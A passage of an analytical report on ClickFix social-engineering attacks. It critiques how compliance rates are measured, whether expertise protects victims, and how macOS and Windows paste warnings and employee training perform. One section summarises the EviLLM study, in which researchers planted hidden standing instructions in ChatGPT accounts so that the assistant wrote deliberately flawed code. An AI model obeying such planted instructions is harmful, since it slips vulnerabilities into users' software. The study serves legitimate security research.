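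ESET (2026) later reported a further rise of 108% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. The two rises cannot be multiplied to give thirteenfold growth in ClickFix since 2024, because they are not consecutive. In the second half of 2025, the type of detection that ESET uses to track ClickFix "nearly vanished" from its data, according to Channel Post MEA's *ESET Threat Report Warns of Rising AI-Driven Attacks, NFC Threats*. Detections of Lumma Stealer, which often arrived through ClickFix, fell by 86% in the same months, after an international operation against it in May 2025.

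The 108% rise is therefore a recovery from a low point, and ESET notes that detections in 2026 are still below their early 2025 level. If detections had fallen to a tenth of their earlier level, for example, a 108% rise would bring them back to about a fifth of it. But ESET thinks the attacks are probably more common than this count suggests, because dozens of its other detections cover the later stages, such as the copied command and the malware.

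ESET's figures by country need similar care. Japan had 14% of the detections in the first half of 2026 and Slovakia had 7%, more than France or Spain. Slovakia has only five to six million people, and its share is most likely high because ESET is based there and has many local customers.

### Counting the people who pressed Enter

Microsoft reported that in early 2025 its Defender Experts, a team that watches customers' computers for signs of attack, saw thousands of devices a month on which a user had run a ClickFix command. This happened even on computers with software designed to detect and respond to intrusions.

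Microsoft's data show that ClickFix works on a substantial number of people. But they don't give a compliance rate, because Microsoft did not report how many people saw the lures and did not run the command.

Microsoft's study also mentions campaigns "targeting thousands" of devices every day, which allows a rough estimate of the compliance rate. If "thousands" means anything from 2,000 to 10,000, the campaigns targeted between 60,000 and 300,000 devices a month, and users ran the command on 2,000 to 10,000 devices a month. The compliance rate would then be between 0.7% and 17%. Even this wide range depends on a guess that both figures cover the same devices and the same months. Microsoft also doesn't define "targeting", which could include sending an email that a filter deleted before anyone read it.

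Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report also attributes 47% of the initial-access cases seen by Defender Experts to ClickFix, according to *Current ClickFix Threat Landscape Developments*, a briefing from RH-ISAC, an American group through which retailers and hotels share security information. Initial-access cases are those in which the team observed how attackers first got in. The 47% sounds more like a compliance rate than the previous Microsoft figure but is further from being one, because it is a share of these cases rather than of the people who were shown a command.

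The 47% is the share of break-ins that began with ClickFix, so it doesn't show what fraction of the people who saw a lure ran the command. It also depends on how common other kinds of break-in are. If email filters blocked more harmful attachments, ClickFix would account for a larger share of break-ins even if it had no more victims.

### The "60% success rate"

Hudson Rock published a picture of the control panel for ErrTraffic, an attack kit that makes a web page look broken. The panel, which criminals use to track a campaign's results, showed 34 views, 20 "downloads" and a "conversion" rate of 58.8% (20 divided by 34).

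In its notes on the panel, Hudson Rock defines a download as a click on the "Fix" button and describes the traffic as "likely a test campaign". But the article's summary refers to "nearly 60% successful infection rates", so someone who read only the summary would mistake the clicks for infections.

The clicks may not have involved commands. Censys found in the kit's source code that only version 3 could give visitors a command to paste. The panel in the picture belonged to version 2, in which clicking the button downloaded a file that the visitor still had to open. Hudson Rock's account conflicts with this, describing version 2 as copying a PowerShell command, but Censys worked from the code itself. Some visitors were also using Android phones, which have no Run dialog. Hudson Rock says the kit offered them malware disguised as a browser update.

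The panel also put Windows at 69% and Android at 36%, which add up to 105%. These can't be shares of the 34 views or the 20 downloads, because no whole number out of 34 or 20 rounds to either percentage. They may be separate click rates for Windows and Android visitors, but Hudson Rock doesn't explain them. The kit's operator can also clear the statistics, so the 34 views may only be those since the last reset.

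Even if all 20 clicks were genuine, a sample of 34 is small, and a 95% confidence interval indicates how far chance alone might have moved the result. The simplest method uses the standard error, √(0.588 × 0.412 ÷ 34), or about 0.084. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 58.8% gives a range from 42% to 75%. Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 42% to 74%.

So the true click rate could have been anywhere from well under half to nearly three quarters. But the calculation assumes that the 34 views were a random sample of potential victims, and they probably weren't. In a test campaign, some of the visitors are likely to be the criminals checking that the button works. If 14 of the 34 views were tests and each ended in a click, only 6 of the 20 real visitors clicked, or 30%, which is below the interval. A larger sample from the same panel would narrow the interval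 but wouldn't remove this problem. It would also cover only one campaign with one lure, while Censys found ErrTraffic panels at 11 web addresses.

### Who holds the missing numbers

Defenders have trouble measuring what share of visitors run the command because the attack moves from one program to another. The browser can record that someone visited the page and copied text, but not what they did in the Run dialog. Security software on the computer can record that the command ran, but not how many other people saw the page and left. Hudson Rock makes a similar point to explain why neither program flags the attack as suspicious.

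Microsoft's Edge browser warns people who open a known ClickFix page, and its Defender software detects many of the commands. Microsoft could in principle combine records from the two programs to estimate what share of people who open a page go on to run the command, but its study does not do this. Such a rate would also be a poor guide to how people behave when they haven't just seen a warning.

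Attackers are better placed to count how many people run the command, because they operate the page and supply the malware. Microsoft found lure pages that report the status of an infection to the attackers through a web server or the messaging service Telegram. RH-ISAC describes a criminal operation, DriveSurge, that chooses the lure most likely to work on each visitor. DriveSurge earns money for each installation, so it has to keep count of them.

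Version 3 of ErrTraffic could count the people who run its command unusually accurately. It gives each visitor a command containing a one-time code, and running the command uses the code to fetch the malware from the criminals' server. Dividing the number of codes used by the number of people who saw the lure would give a very close estimate of the compliance rate. Censys explained the mechanism but published no such totals.

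*Contagious Interview* (Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion) examines log files from servers that a North Korean group had failed to secure. The group approached people who worked in cryptocurrency with false job offers and sent them to a website for a skills test. During the test, applicants saw an error, for example with their camera, and instructions to paste a command that would supposedly download an update. The servers kept separate files for people who started the test, people who submitted details and people whose computers began to download the malware. They also emailed the attackers when someone ran the download command.

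The researchers used logs from a few servers to identify over 230 people who engaged with these lures between mid-January and the end of March 2025. Their summary calls all of them victims, but the total combines people who only took the test with those who went on to the infection stage. The researchers didn't publish a number for each stage, so readers can't tell how many ran the command.

Separate totals would have given a real rate, but only for applicants who had started the test. That rate would have left out people who ignored the invitation or became suspicious of the website before the test began. Anyone calculating it would also have to remove the attackers' own trial runs, which appeared in the logs under names such as "test user".

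### Workplace tests

Employers could measure compliance more safely, since many already send their staff imitation phishing emails and know exactly how many people received them. Fortra's *2025 phishing simulation benchmark report* covers 14 million recipients in more than 7,500 campaigns. It measures whether people report the message, click a link, complete a form or open an attachment, but not whether they run a command.

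Beauceron Security's *Beauceron Launches Industry-First ClickFix Phishing Simulations* describes a test that comes closer to measuring how many people run the command. The company offers employers five imitation ClickFix attacks with a realistic web page, and tracks who clicks the link and who then clicks the button that copies the text. It doesn't track what happens after that, so an employee who pasted the text, saw a command and pressed Cancel would look the same as one who pressed Enter. A fuller test could use a harmless command that sent a signal to the employer when it ran, although some employers might not want staff to practise something they should never do.

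Ordinary phishing tests don't measure how many people would run a ClickFix command, but they do show how much response rates can vary between lures. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) sent three false emails to 450 students each. Of those who received each email, 42% clicked in the one labelled "DoIT", 45% in "PayPal" and 78% in "Quadmania". The students came from one university, and over 90% opened each email, so most of the difference must come from what happened after they opened it. There is no reason to expect response rates to vary less between ClickFix lures, so a rate measured with one lure depends on that lure as well as on the people who saw it.

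The researchers also sent the students a survey. Of the respondents who had received the "DoIT" email, 75% had clicked, compared with 42% of everyone who was sent it. People who clicked were far more likely to end up in the survey, so a rate based on the survey alone would have been much too high.

*Hooked* (2024) shows an even wider gap in a test with QR codes that led to a survey asking for an email address. On a research campus with 7,500 employees and 17,500 students, 37 people scanned a code and 30 of them entered an address. That is 81% of those who scanned, but only 0.12% of the people on the campus. The compliance rate among people who noticed a code lies somewhere in between, but it can't be calculated because the number who noticed one and walked past is unknown.

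Attackers seem to know that the setting matters. *Captchageddon*, by the browser-security company Guardio, describes how criminals moved from cheap pop-ups shown to huge numbers of people to fake CAPTCHAs on hacked websites, placed where a visitor would expect a check. They did this partly to get a larger share of visitors to run the command. Compliance therefore probably differs a good deal between a pop-up on a pirate film site and a check on a trusted website, though Guardio doesn't give a figure for either.

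### A study that counted what people did

In *User Profiles*, Somé, Airan and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that tested whether people would take the steps that could give a website access to their whole disk. The experiment had a known number of participants and recorded what they did, but it did not involve pasting a command.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The apparent task was to download a questionnaire, fill it in, save the answers as a PDF and send them back, for €3. Participants could download the questionnaire as a ZIP file, let the website write it into a folder, or copy it from an online code repository. They could return the PDF through an ordinary upload window or give the website access to the folder that contained it, in which case the browser asked for their permission.

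The dangerous combination was unpacking a ZIP file and then giving the website access to the unpacked folder. An attacker can hide a symbolic link, a tiny file that points to another place, in the ZIP file. If the link points to the top level of the disk, anyone on a Mac or Linux computer who takes both steps exposes every file their account can open. The researchers left the link out, so no participant was at risk.

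Of the 38 participants with valid results, 34 downloaded the ZIP file and 23 returned their answers through folder access. Nineteen did both (50%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 65%). When the researchers asked whether anything had seemed suspicious, most participants said no or had nothing to report, and one replied, "I didn't even think of security."

This is better evidence than the ErrTraffic panel, because the researchers knew who took part and recorded the whole sequence. It shows that people will readily give a website a powerful permission during what looks like a routine task. But half is not an estimate of how many people would obey a ClickFix page, because the participants had agreed to join a study, were being paid for it, and had good reason to think the website was legitimate.

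The study also did little to persuade anyone to take the dangerous route. Since 89% of participants chose the ZIP file and 61% chose folder access, about 54% would have done both if the two choices were unrelated. The 50% result therefore seems to reflect two everyday preferences, and it may be too low for a real attack, where the attacker would have removed the safer options. It may also be too high, because the 38 participants exclude people who didn't submit their answers, including anyone who became suspicious and left. The researchers had aimed to recruit 50 people, and 19 out of 50 would be 38%.

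### Why a low rate is enough

Criminals need far fewer than half of their visitors to run the command. In April 2025 Microsoft found one advertising operation that could send tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of people to scam pages in a day, although only some of those pages were ClickFix lures. The numbers in the following example are invented, but the size of the audience is realistic.

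| Stage of an invented campaign | People | Share of those who saw the page |
|---|---|---|
| See the fake check | 100,000 | 100% |
| Click the box, which copies the command | 20,000 | 20% |
| Open the Run dialog | 1,000 | 1% |
| Paste the command and press Enter | 500 | 0.5% |

The compliance rate is 0.5%, but the criminals could correctly advertise a "conversion rate" of 20% by counting clicks. An investigator who could see only the people who had opened the Run dialog would correctly find that half of them were infected.

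For the attacker, 500 victims may be plenty. If the stolen passwords from each computer sold for $10, 80 victims, a compliance rate of 0.08%, would pay for an $800 copy of ErrTraffic. One infected computer can be enough to let attackers into a company. If 1,000 employees each see the lure once and each independently has a 0.5% chance of running the command, the chance that at least one runs it is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%.

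The number of victims can also rise while people get better at refusing. If the audience in the example doubled to 200,000 and the compliance rate fell from 0.5% to 0.3%, there would be 600 victims instead of 500. A report based on infected computers would show 20% growth but would not show that a larger share of people had refused.

A compliance rate of 0.5% would not mean that the other 99.5% had judged the command correctly. In the invented campaign, 80,000 people never clicked the box, so they had no command to judge. Some may have been on phones, and others may have lost interest in the page. Of the 1,000 who opened the Run dialog, the 500 who stopped there are the only ones who might have read the command and rejected it.

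## Whether technical knowledge protects people

If people run ClickFix commands because they don't understand them, people who do understand them should run them less often. No published study seems to have tested this with a ClickFix lure. Most of the evidence is about which people the attackers chose to target, and the rest comes mainly from one small experiment with programmers.

### What investigators record about victims

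Investigators usually describe the victim's employer but not the victim. Microsoft (2025), for example, lists the industries that one campaign targeted, including government, finance, transport and education. A finance company employs programmers as well as receptionists, so readers can't tell from the list how technically skilled the people who pasted the command were.

Rapid7's *ClickFix Phishing Campaign Masquerading as a Claude Installer* (2026) is more detailed but also omits the victims' jobs. Rapid7, which monitors its customers' computers for attacks, recovered the pasted line from the Run dialog's history and traced the malware through several layers of scripts. The line gave a Windows app package to a program that doesn't normally open such packages. An administrator might have noticed this mismatch, but readers can't tell whether any administrators missed it.

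One of the few exceptions is a case that Switzerland's national cyber security office, the NCSC, described in late 2025. A fake recruiter contacted a software developer on LinkedIn and, after some straightforward questions, asked for a short introductory video. The attack began with a supposed upload error. The case shows that attackers try ClickFix-style stories on developers, but a single case can't show how often they succeed.

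### Job seekers in cryptocurrency

The largest record of victims' jobs comes from server logs that Milenkoski and colleagues examined from fake North Korean job interviews. These campaigns, which security companies call Contagious Interview, have run since at least December 2022. The attackers first targeted software developers, asking them to download an infected coding project. In early 2025, the security company Sekoia (2025) found that they had added ClickFix, using interview websites that reported a blocked camera.

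Sekoia collected 184 invitations from these websites, and none was for a software development job. Most were for managers, in areas such as business development and asset management. Sekoia suggests that this "may reflect" a strategy of targeting people with limited technical expertise, who would be less likely to recognise the command as harmful. MITRE lists Contagious Interview as a user of ClickFix but doesn't describe the victims' jobs or skills.

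The attackers almost certainly chose non-technical jobs on purpose, since 184 invitations in an industry full of programmers would be very unlikely to miss all the programmers by chance, but their reason is less clear. Nine of the 14 companies they impersonated provide centralised financial services, in which a company handles its customers' cryptocurrency. The attackers may have targeted asset managers, for example, because of the money these people could access, regardless of how much they knew about commands.

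The lure gives Sekoia's explanation some support. The attackers left the command readable, so someone familiar with commands could have seen that it would download a file and run a script. The Windows command supposedly repaired a camera, but its file names referred to Nvidia, a company known for graphics chips. On Macs, the attackers offered "FFMPEG drivers", although FFmpeg is a video-processing program, not a driver. A programmer was more likely than a marketing manager to notice these mistakes.

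The attackers had also prepared for people who checked the file first. If a request for it did not seem to come from the expected program, their server sent something harmless, which for Windows was a real driver. An applicant who opened the address in a browser to check it would probably have found nothing wrong.

Milenkoski and colleagues found that most of the people in the attackers' logs worked in cryptocurrency, mainly in marketing and finance. This matches the invitations Sekoia reported, but it doesn't show that people in these jobs are easier to fool. If the attackers invite 20 marketing managers for every programmer, their logs will contain about 20 times as many marketing managers as programmers, even if both groups respond at the same rate.

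North Korean groups still target developers as well. GitLab, a website where programmers share code, banned 131 accounts in 2025 for distributing malicious projects that it attributes to North Korea. DomainTools' *DPRK Contagious Interview* (2026) describes how the attackers get developers to run such code as part of ordinary hiring and coding routines. Sophos reports that the group targets technology professionals and sometimes uses ClickFix in fake skills assessments. The attackers seem to match the request to the job, so a manager is typically told that their camera isn't working, while a programmer is asked to try out some code. Recorded Future (2026) observed that ClickFix attackers in general need to change only the lure to suit the victim.

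### Two maintainers, two outcomes

Technical experts fall for closely related tricks. Jason Saayman is the lead maintainer of Axios, a package that programmers build into their software. In 2026 attackers invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a Microsoft Teams meeting, where he saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He installed the missing item because he "presumed it was something to do with teams", according to his account, which the programmer Willison quotes.

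The update that Saayman described installing gave the attackers remote access to his computer. According to The Hacker News (2026), they used this access to steal his publishing credentials and release two infected versions of Axios. SecurityWeek reports that these were online for about three hours and that over 3 million users probably installed them. Saayman did not describe pasting a command, so the attack was not necessarily ClickFix.

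The attackers approached other well-known maintainers too. The Hacker News reports that one of them, Wessman, refused to install an app and then to run a terminal command. Both men write software that other programmers depend on, so a difference in technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the different outcomes. Willison suggests that time pressure matters. He often has to install meeting software at the last moment, and he clicks "yes" as fast as he can to avoid being late.

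### Installation pages for programming tools

For programmers, pasting a command from a website is often normal. Many popular tools have installation instructions like this invented one:

`curl https://soup.example/install.sh | bash`

The first part downloads a script from the address, and the vertical bar passes it to `bash`, a shell, which runs it. An experienced programmer understands the whole line but still doesn't know what the script will do.

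Push Security's *InstallFix* describes how criminals exploited this habit in March 2026. They copied the installation page of Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, changed nothing important except the commands, and bought Google advertisements that appeared above the real page in search results. They didn't need a fake error message or human check, because visitors had come to install something. Expel's *InstallFix* notes that the genuine instructions also involve copying a line into a terminal, and that the fake pages were common a month after the first report.

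The genuine command on an installation page downloads and runs a program the user hasn't seen, so users can't recognize a fake command by noticing that it does the same. The two commands differ in the web address they download from. To tell them apart, users need to know which addresses belong to the tool's maker, and being skilled with commands doesn't give them that knowledge. Push Security thinks almost nobody reads the address, but it did not measure this. In the Mac commands it published, the attackers had encoded the address, so users could not have read it without decoding it.

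Dan Foley told 404 Media that a search for a Claude Code plugin had led him to a copy of the official help pages, hosted on the website-building service Squarespace. He decoded the address in the page's command and found that the command downloaded software from an unrelated site. Few people without technical training could have done that, but his skill helped only because he decided to check the command.

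Even careful reading might not have protected programmers on fake pages for Homebrew, a tool that installs other software on Macs. Kohler and Lopez explain in *Brewing Trouble* that in September 2025 the attackers blocked selecting the command by hand, so visitors had to use a "Copy" button. The button could add an extra command that the page did not display. Homebrew would install as expected while the malware also downloaded. A programmer would have had to reread the command after pasting it to notice the addition.

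These campaigns show that criminals consider developers worth targeting. Kohler and Lopez point out that a developer's computer can hold credentials and give access to a company's internal systems. Datadog Security Labs also found fake GitHub projects that impersonated technology companies and sent Mac users to ClickFix pages. But none of these investigators reported how many experienced developers ran the commands. Amateurs also use Claude Code, so a victim of the fake Claude Code installation page may never have used a terminal.

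### The EviLLM experiment

In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who can program notice when someone has tampered with code they got from ChatGPT. The main analysis covers 21 students, mostly postgraduates with formal security training. On a scale from "no experience" to "expert", one rated their programming expertise as beginner, 12 as intermediate and eight as advanced.

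Each participant used ChatGPT to write two Python programs, one to save website visitors' comments in a database and retrieve the latest five, and one to encrypt and decrypt messages. There was no time limit, and most people took about half an hour. The researchers tried to get a security flaw into each program. The flaw in the comments program would let a visitor type text that the database would run as a command, and the flaw in the other program would make the encryption weak.

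For eight participants, the researchers put secret standing instructions in the ChatGPT account, so ChatGPT itself wrote and displayed the flawed code. The other 13 used a browser with a malicious add-on. They saw ChatGPT's original code, but when they clicked "Copy", the add-on put a flawed version on the clipboard. Only these 13 could paste something different from what they had seen, as could happen on the false Homebrew pages.

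| | Submitted both flaws | Submitted neither |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code on the screen (8 people) | 7 | 1 |
| Flawed code substituted on copying (13 people) | 10 | 3 |

It appears that none of the 21 participants recognised the attack. The paper's summary describes the 17 who submitted both flaws as not having noticed them. In their notes on individual participants, the researchers attribute two of the four clean results to shortcomings in the attack. Another participant escaped because they typed the code out by hand. The last noticed some wrong text after pasting but took it for a previous participant's leftovers.

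Experience made little visible difference. Six of the eight advanced programmers submitted both flaws, as did ten of the 12 intermediate ones and the single beginner. The correlation between expertise and the number of flaws submitted was −0.14, where −1 would mean greater expertise always went with fewer flaws. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.31, so the true effect could be substantial protection or none. The two advanced programmers who submitted clean code were the two whom the attack had failed to reach properly.

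Participants who said they had considered that ChatGPT's answers might be malicious submitted fewer flaws (a correlation of −0.44). This was one of nine such correlations, and the researchers asked the question after the tasks, so it is weak evidence that suspicion helps.

In an earlier pilot of the add-on with 22 other people, four of the eight doctoral students noticed something wrong, but none of the 14 master's students did. One of the four pasted the code twice, once after using the "Copy" button and once after selecting it by hand, and found that the two versions did not match. Advanced training may have helped, but the researchers improved the add-on after the pilot, and none of the four doctoral students in the main experiment recognised the attack.

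The experiment differs from ClickFix in several ways. Participants had asked for the code, from a service that the study required them to use. They submitted it on a web page and did not have to run a command that would attack their own computers. Someone could also read the code carefully and miss the flaws, whereas a programmer can fairly easily recognise an instruction to download and run an unknown program. The experiment included no complete novices, so it can't show whether experts do better than novices.

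### What would settle the question

Expertise may protect people only when a request is unusual for them. If so, an administrator would refuse a fake CAPTCHA's command but might accept a fake installation command after pasting dozens of real ones. Or expertise may help very little because experts, like other people, don't read commands before running them.

Both explanations predict that experts will fall for false installation pages, so those campaigns aren't evidence for one over the other. EviLLM isn't either, because getting code from ChatGPT was ordinary for most of its participants. The attackers' choices are slight evidence that expertise protects against unusual requests, because they would have less reason to give managers and developers different stories if the broken-camera story worked equally well on everyone. But the attackers have also tried ClickFix on technology professionals,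 and no one has published their success rate with either group.

*Phishing in an Academic Community* compared people by knowledge, though it tested links in emails instead of commands. Students with cyber security training were less likely to click, but those who said they understood what phishing is were more likely to click than those who had never heard of it. Some may have learned the word because they had just been caught.

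A direct test would show experts and novices either a fake human check or a false installation page, each with the same harmless command that reports when someone runs it. The explanations predict different results:

| If this is true | Fake human check | False installation page |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise protects only against unusual requests | Experts run the command less often than novices | Both groups run it about equally often |
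| Expertise helps little because experts don't read | Both groups run it about equally often | Both groups run it about equally often |
| Experts read the command and judge it correctly | Experts run it less often | Experts run it less often |

The researchers would also need to vary the command, showing an obviously wrong address to some participants and hiding it from others. If experts refused more often when the address was visible, they must have been reading the command. A genuine installation page would be a useful control, because someone who refuses every command would avoid the attack without judging any of them.

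If 10% of novices and 5% of experts ran the command, such a test would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the two groups on two lures, with different people seeing each lure, would require over 1,700 people, about 80 times as many as Ryu and colleagues analysed.

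## Whether warnings and training stop people

No one seems to have run such a test, but Microsoft and Apple have built warnings that interrupt people as they paste a command. If victims run commands mainly because they never stop to think, a pause should stop many of them. People who have thought about it and believe the lure also need a reason to change their minds.

### The warning in Windows Terminal

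Windows Terminal can display a warning when someone pastes text with more than one line. A line break can act like pressing Enter, so the first lines may run before the person has looked at them. Microsoft suggested that these warnings deterred some early victims. If they did, that would help explain why many attackers moved to the Run dialog.

Microsoft did not count the people who stopped at the warning. The Run dialog had other advantages, such as speed, and attackers who only wanted to avoid the warning could have kept using Windows Terminal by putting the whole command on one line.

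In February 2026, some attackers switched to Windows Terminal. SecurityWeek's *ClickFix Attack Uses Windows Terminal to Evade Detection* describes fake CAPTCHA pages that told visitors to open it by pressing the Windows key and X, then I. Microsoft said that Windows Terminal "appears more trustworthy to users" because administrators normally work in it, and that using it avoids protections designed for the Run dialog. For the later TerminalFix campaign, Microsoft added that complex scripts of several lines are more likely to run successfully in a terminal.

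The warning is meant for scripts of several lines. If it had driven attackers out of Windows Terminal, they would be unlikely to return with longer scripts unless it now lost them few victims or something else made up for the loss. Some TerminalFix victims may never have seen the warning, because the instructions sent people to either Windows Terminal or PowerShell, which can run in its own window. The command also falsely reassured those who ran it. It printed a message that Cloudflare's verification was starting and, after launching the malware, a green line confirming that the visitor was not a robot.

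Microsoft's accounts of how victims think don't settle the matter either. In 2025 it assessed that attackers were relying on people not knowing the Run dialog, and in 2026 that Windows Terminal looks more trustworthy. Each may be true of some victims, but together they could explain attackers switching from either tool to the other.

### Apple's paste warning

In March 2026, Apple added its own warning to macOS 26.4. According to MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026), the message is headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked" and tells users that their Mac has not been harmed and that scammers often encourage people to paste text into Terminal. It lists websites, chat agents, apps, files and phone calls as sources of such instructions. Users can still paste the text by clicking "Paste Anyway".

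The Windows warning is about line breaks, which mean little to a novice. Apple's message describes the fraud, so someone partway through a fake human-verification check can read what is happening to them.

Only some people see it. According to Apple's *Terminal and script protections*, all of these conditions must hold:

- The user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days.
- The Mac has no common programming tools on it.
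- The text comes from a web browser, an email or messaging program, or one of a few similar apps.

The warning also doesn't appear in the first 24 hours after someone sets up the Mac. According to *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, an outside analysis by acodega, clicking "Paste Anyway" once turns the warning off permanently.

Suppose a Mac owner follows genuine advice from a help forum in April, sees the warning and correctly clicks "Paste Anyway". In June the same person pastes a command from a fraudulent page about disk space and sees no warning, so the only warning they have ever seen was a false alarm.

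Refusing to paste may not protect a user for long either. According to acodega, the warning stays on after a user clicks "Don't Paste", but opening Terminal restarts the 30-day count. If so, someone who refuses, closes Terminal and tries again the next day gets no second warning. Some lures rely on reappearing after people refuse, as the "certificate installation" pop-up did, and a warning that appears once a month is a weak defence against them.

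The exemption for people with programming tools covers anyone who has installed one of more than 30 programs, whether or not they use it. It spares programmers constant warnings, which many would find intolerable, but it also likely covers the people targeted by the fake installation pages for Claude Code and Homebrew.

### Whether Apple looks at the command

According to Apple's guide, the Mac's warning appears regardless of what the command contains. For example, acodega found that even the words "hello world" set it off under the right conditions, and concluded that Apple looks only at where the text came from. But a heading like "Possible malware" suggests that the Mac has examined the command and found something wrong, and *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, 2026) describes the feature as a scan of commands before they run.

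The confusion probably arises because the same update added a separate block that does check for malware. This block works in any terminal program, including those made by other companies. XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS, monitors the programs that a pasted command starts for behaviour typical of malware, and checks the web addresses they contact against a list of known malicious sites. If it finds a match, it stops the command and shows a "Malware Detected, Paste Blocked" alert, which has no "Paste Anyway" button, according to MacRumors.

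Wardle (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's scanner in *No Paste for You!* and found that when someone pastes text, macOS sends the scanner the text, the program it came from, and the program it is going to. So acodega's statement that Apple doesn't inspect what people paste is correct for the warning but too broad for macOS as a whole.

The block protects people without requiring their judgement, but it has to recognise something bad about the command. The warning can appear for a new attack, but the user then has to decide whether to paste. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* advises people not to paste a command unless they are certain what it does and where it came from. A few lines later, it allows "Paste Anyway" for anyone who is certain that the source is trustworthy. Victims who believe that a fraudulent page belongs to Apple would meet this second condition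 even if they didn't know what the command does.

BlockBlock, a free Mac security program, added a similar protection a month before Apple did. Wardle (2026), in *ClickFix*, explains that when someone pastes with the keyboard, the program pauses the terminal, displays the text and waits for permission. The user can then read the command, although this helps little if the command is encoded. BlockBlock doesn't catch text pasted with a right-click.

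*Attack Techniques* (ericlaw, 2024) explains that a Windows program can check whether the clipboard's text came from a website, have Windows classify that website's security zone, and warn the user if necessary.

### What the attackers' moves prove

In April 2026 Xhaflaire, who works for Jamf, a security company focused on Apple devices, reported a Mac campaign that avoided Terminal. A fake page styled like Apple's offered to free up disk space. Its button opened Script Editor, an Apple program for writing and running small automated tasks, with the harmful script already filled in, so the victim only had to run it. Because nobody pasted anything into Terminal, Apple's new warning never appeared.

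9to5Mac's *Security Bite* (2026) presented this as a way around the warning. The timing fits, since Jamf published its report about two weeks after Apple released the update, but Xhaflaire did not report when the campaign began or how many people fell for it. Attackers might also have preferred the new method even if Apple had changed nothing, because the victim no longer has to find Terminal or paste anything.

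The attackers still had to get people past prompts. The browser asks the visitor for permission to open Script Editor, and on the updated macOS, Script Editor then warns that the script comes from an unidentified developer. The attackers may have expected people to click through these prompts more readily than a message about scammers. That would be a point in favour of Apple's wording of the scammer message, but it is a guess about the attackers' thinking.

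Other attackers kept using Terminal. Netskope's *macOS ClickFix Campaign* (2026) described one such operation on 20 April, and Microsoft observed another that month. These attackers may have found that enough people ignored the warning, or that enough Macs still lacked the update. Neither company counted victims, so it is impossible to tell which.

An earlier obstacle may have helped make ClickFix popular on Macs. 9to5Mac links its rise in 2025 to macOS Sequoia, which removed a quick way to open software that Apple hadn't approved. Users now had to go into the system settings first, and criminals who relied on fake installers lost business. Microsoft found that the operation it was following had switched from installers to Terminal commands, which avoid some of the checks macOS makes on applications. The extra steps probably put some people off, but attackers also had this technical reason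 to switch, and the switch doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

The difficulty is that an attacker's income depends on two things at once: how many people run the command, and how many of those commands the security software stops. In this invented example, 100,000 people see each version of a lure:

| | Run dialog | Windows Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| People who run the command | 500 | 400 |
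| Commands that security software stops | 300 | 160 |
| Infected computers | 200 | 240 |

A sensible attacker would move to Windows Terminal, even though people refuse more often there. A change of method shows at most that attackers expected better results from the new one, so it would be wrong to conclude from the move alone that people had learned to distrust the Run dialog.

Neither company seems to have published direct measurements, which would be much more useful. Apple's guide explains in detail when the warning appears but gives no figures for its effect. The most informative figure would be the share of people who clicked "Paste Anyway" on commands later found to be harmful. It would still need a comparison with people who saw no warning, because some of those who stopped might have done so anyway. Comparing infections on Macs with and without the update would also help, if researchers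 accounted for the possibility that people who update promptly are more careful in other ways.

### Reading commands or remembering one rule

Training might work better than a warning because people would know about the fraud before they encountered it. Employers could teach staff to read commands, or teach them one rule, that no genuine website verification requires running a command.

Microsoft's 2025 study recommends making sure that users "are aware of what they copy and paste", which sounds like advice to examine the text. After TerminalFix, Microsoft also recommended training employees to recognise fake CAPTCHA pages with instructions to paste commands into Terminal or the Run dialog. Employees can learn to do this without knowing anything about commands.

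The rule has a large advantage against fake human checks because people can apply it before they see any command. It also takes far less time to learn than PowerShell.

But many ClickFix lures don't mention verification. How well each lesson works depends on the story:

| Lure | Does the rule about verification cover it? | Would reading the command help? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake CAPTCHA with a false verification ID | Yes | No, because the working part is out of view |
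| Encoded command to free up disk space | No | Very little |
| Repair for a "blocked camera" in a fake job interview | No | Yes, for someone who knows commands |
| Fake installation page for a programming tool | No | Only if the address is readable and the person knows the real one |

A broader rule, such as never running a command on the instructions of a website or a caller, would cover all four, but it would also forbid much honest advice. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026), a column about Apple computers, complains that macOS offers no ordinary program for some maintenance jobs, so users have to copy and paste commands instead. The column calls this "training for a ClickFix attack".

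Another column from The Eclectic Light Company argues that this habit is fairly new. For many years, the author's editor at the magazine *MacFormat* allowed Terminal commands in the question-and-answer pages only when there was no alternative. Search engines and AI assistants now tend to answer Mac questions with commands because they work mainly with text. The author finds it bizarre that people paste commands that must look like gibberish to them, and blames companies for building defences without trying to change this behaviour.

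That is one writer's experience rather than a measurement, and it is a little unfair to Apple, whose warning does try to teach people about the fraud. But it points to a weakness in the broader rule, because a Mac owner who has solved several problems by pasting commands has good evidence that the rule is wrong.

How practical it is to treat every request to run a command as suspicious therefore depends on a person's work. A receptionist may never need to run a command and can follow this rule easily. The rule would quickly become useless to a programmer, whose work regularly requires running commands. Apple's conditions for showing its warning select users much like the receptionist, for whom the rule has few exceptions.

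None of these sources tested either lesson on people.

### What the phishing studies found

The closest evidence comes from training against phishing emails. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group. During 2024 they sent these employees over 13,000 imitation phishing emails, up to ten per person. Anyone who clicked a link, downloaded a file or entered personal information had to complete a short lesson before going back to work.

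The emails' success rate fell from 8.5% in January to about 4.2% in the last three months of the year. The researchers credit the training, which may well have helped, but they describe no comparison group that received the emails without the lessons. Staff may have become more careful simply because they knew tests were arriving every month.

The emails also varied widely in difficulty. One that imitated a notification from a project-management program fooled 36% of its recipients, while two others fooled nobody. Different groups received different emails, so easier emails later in the year could explain some of the fall.

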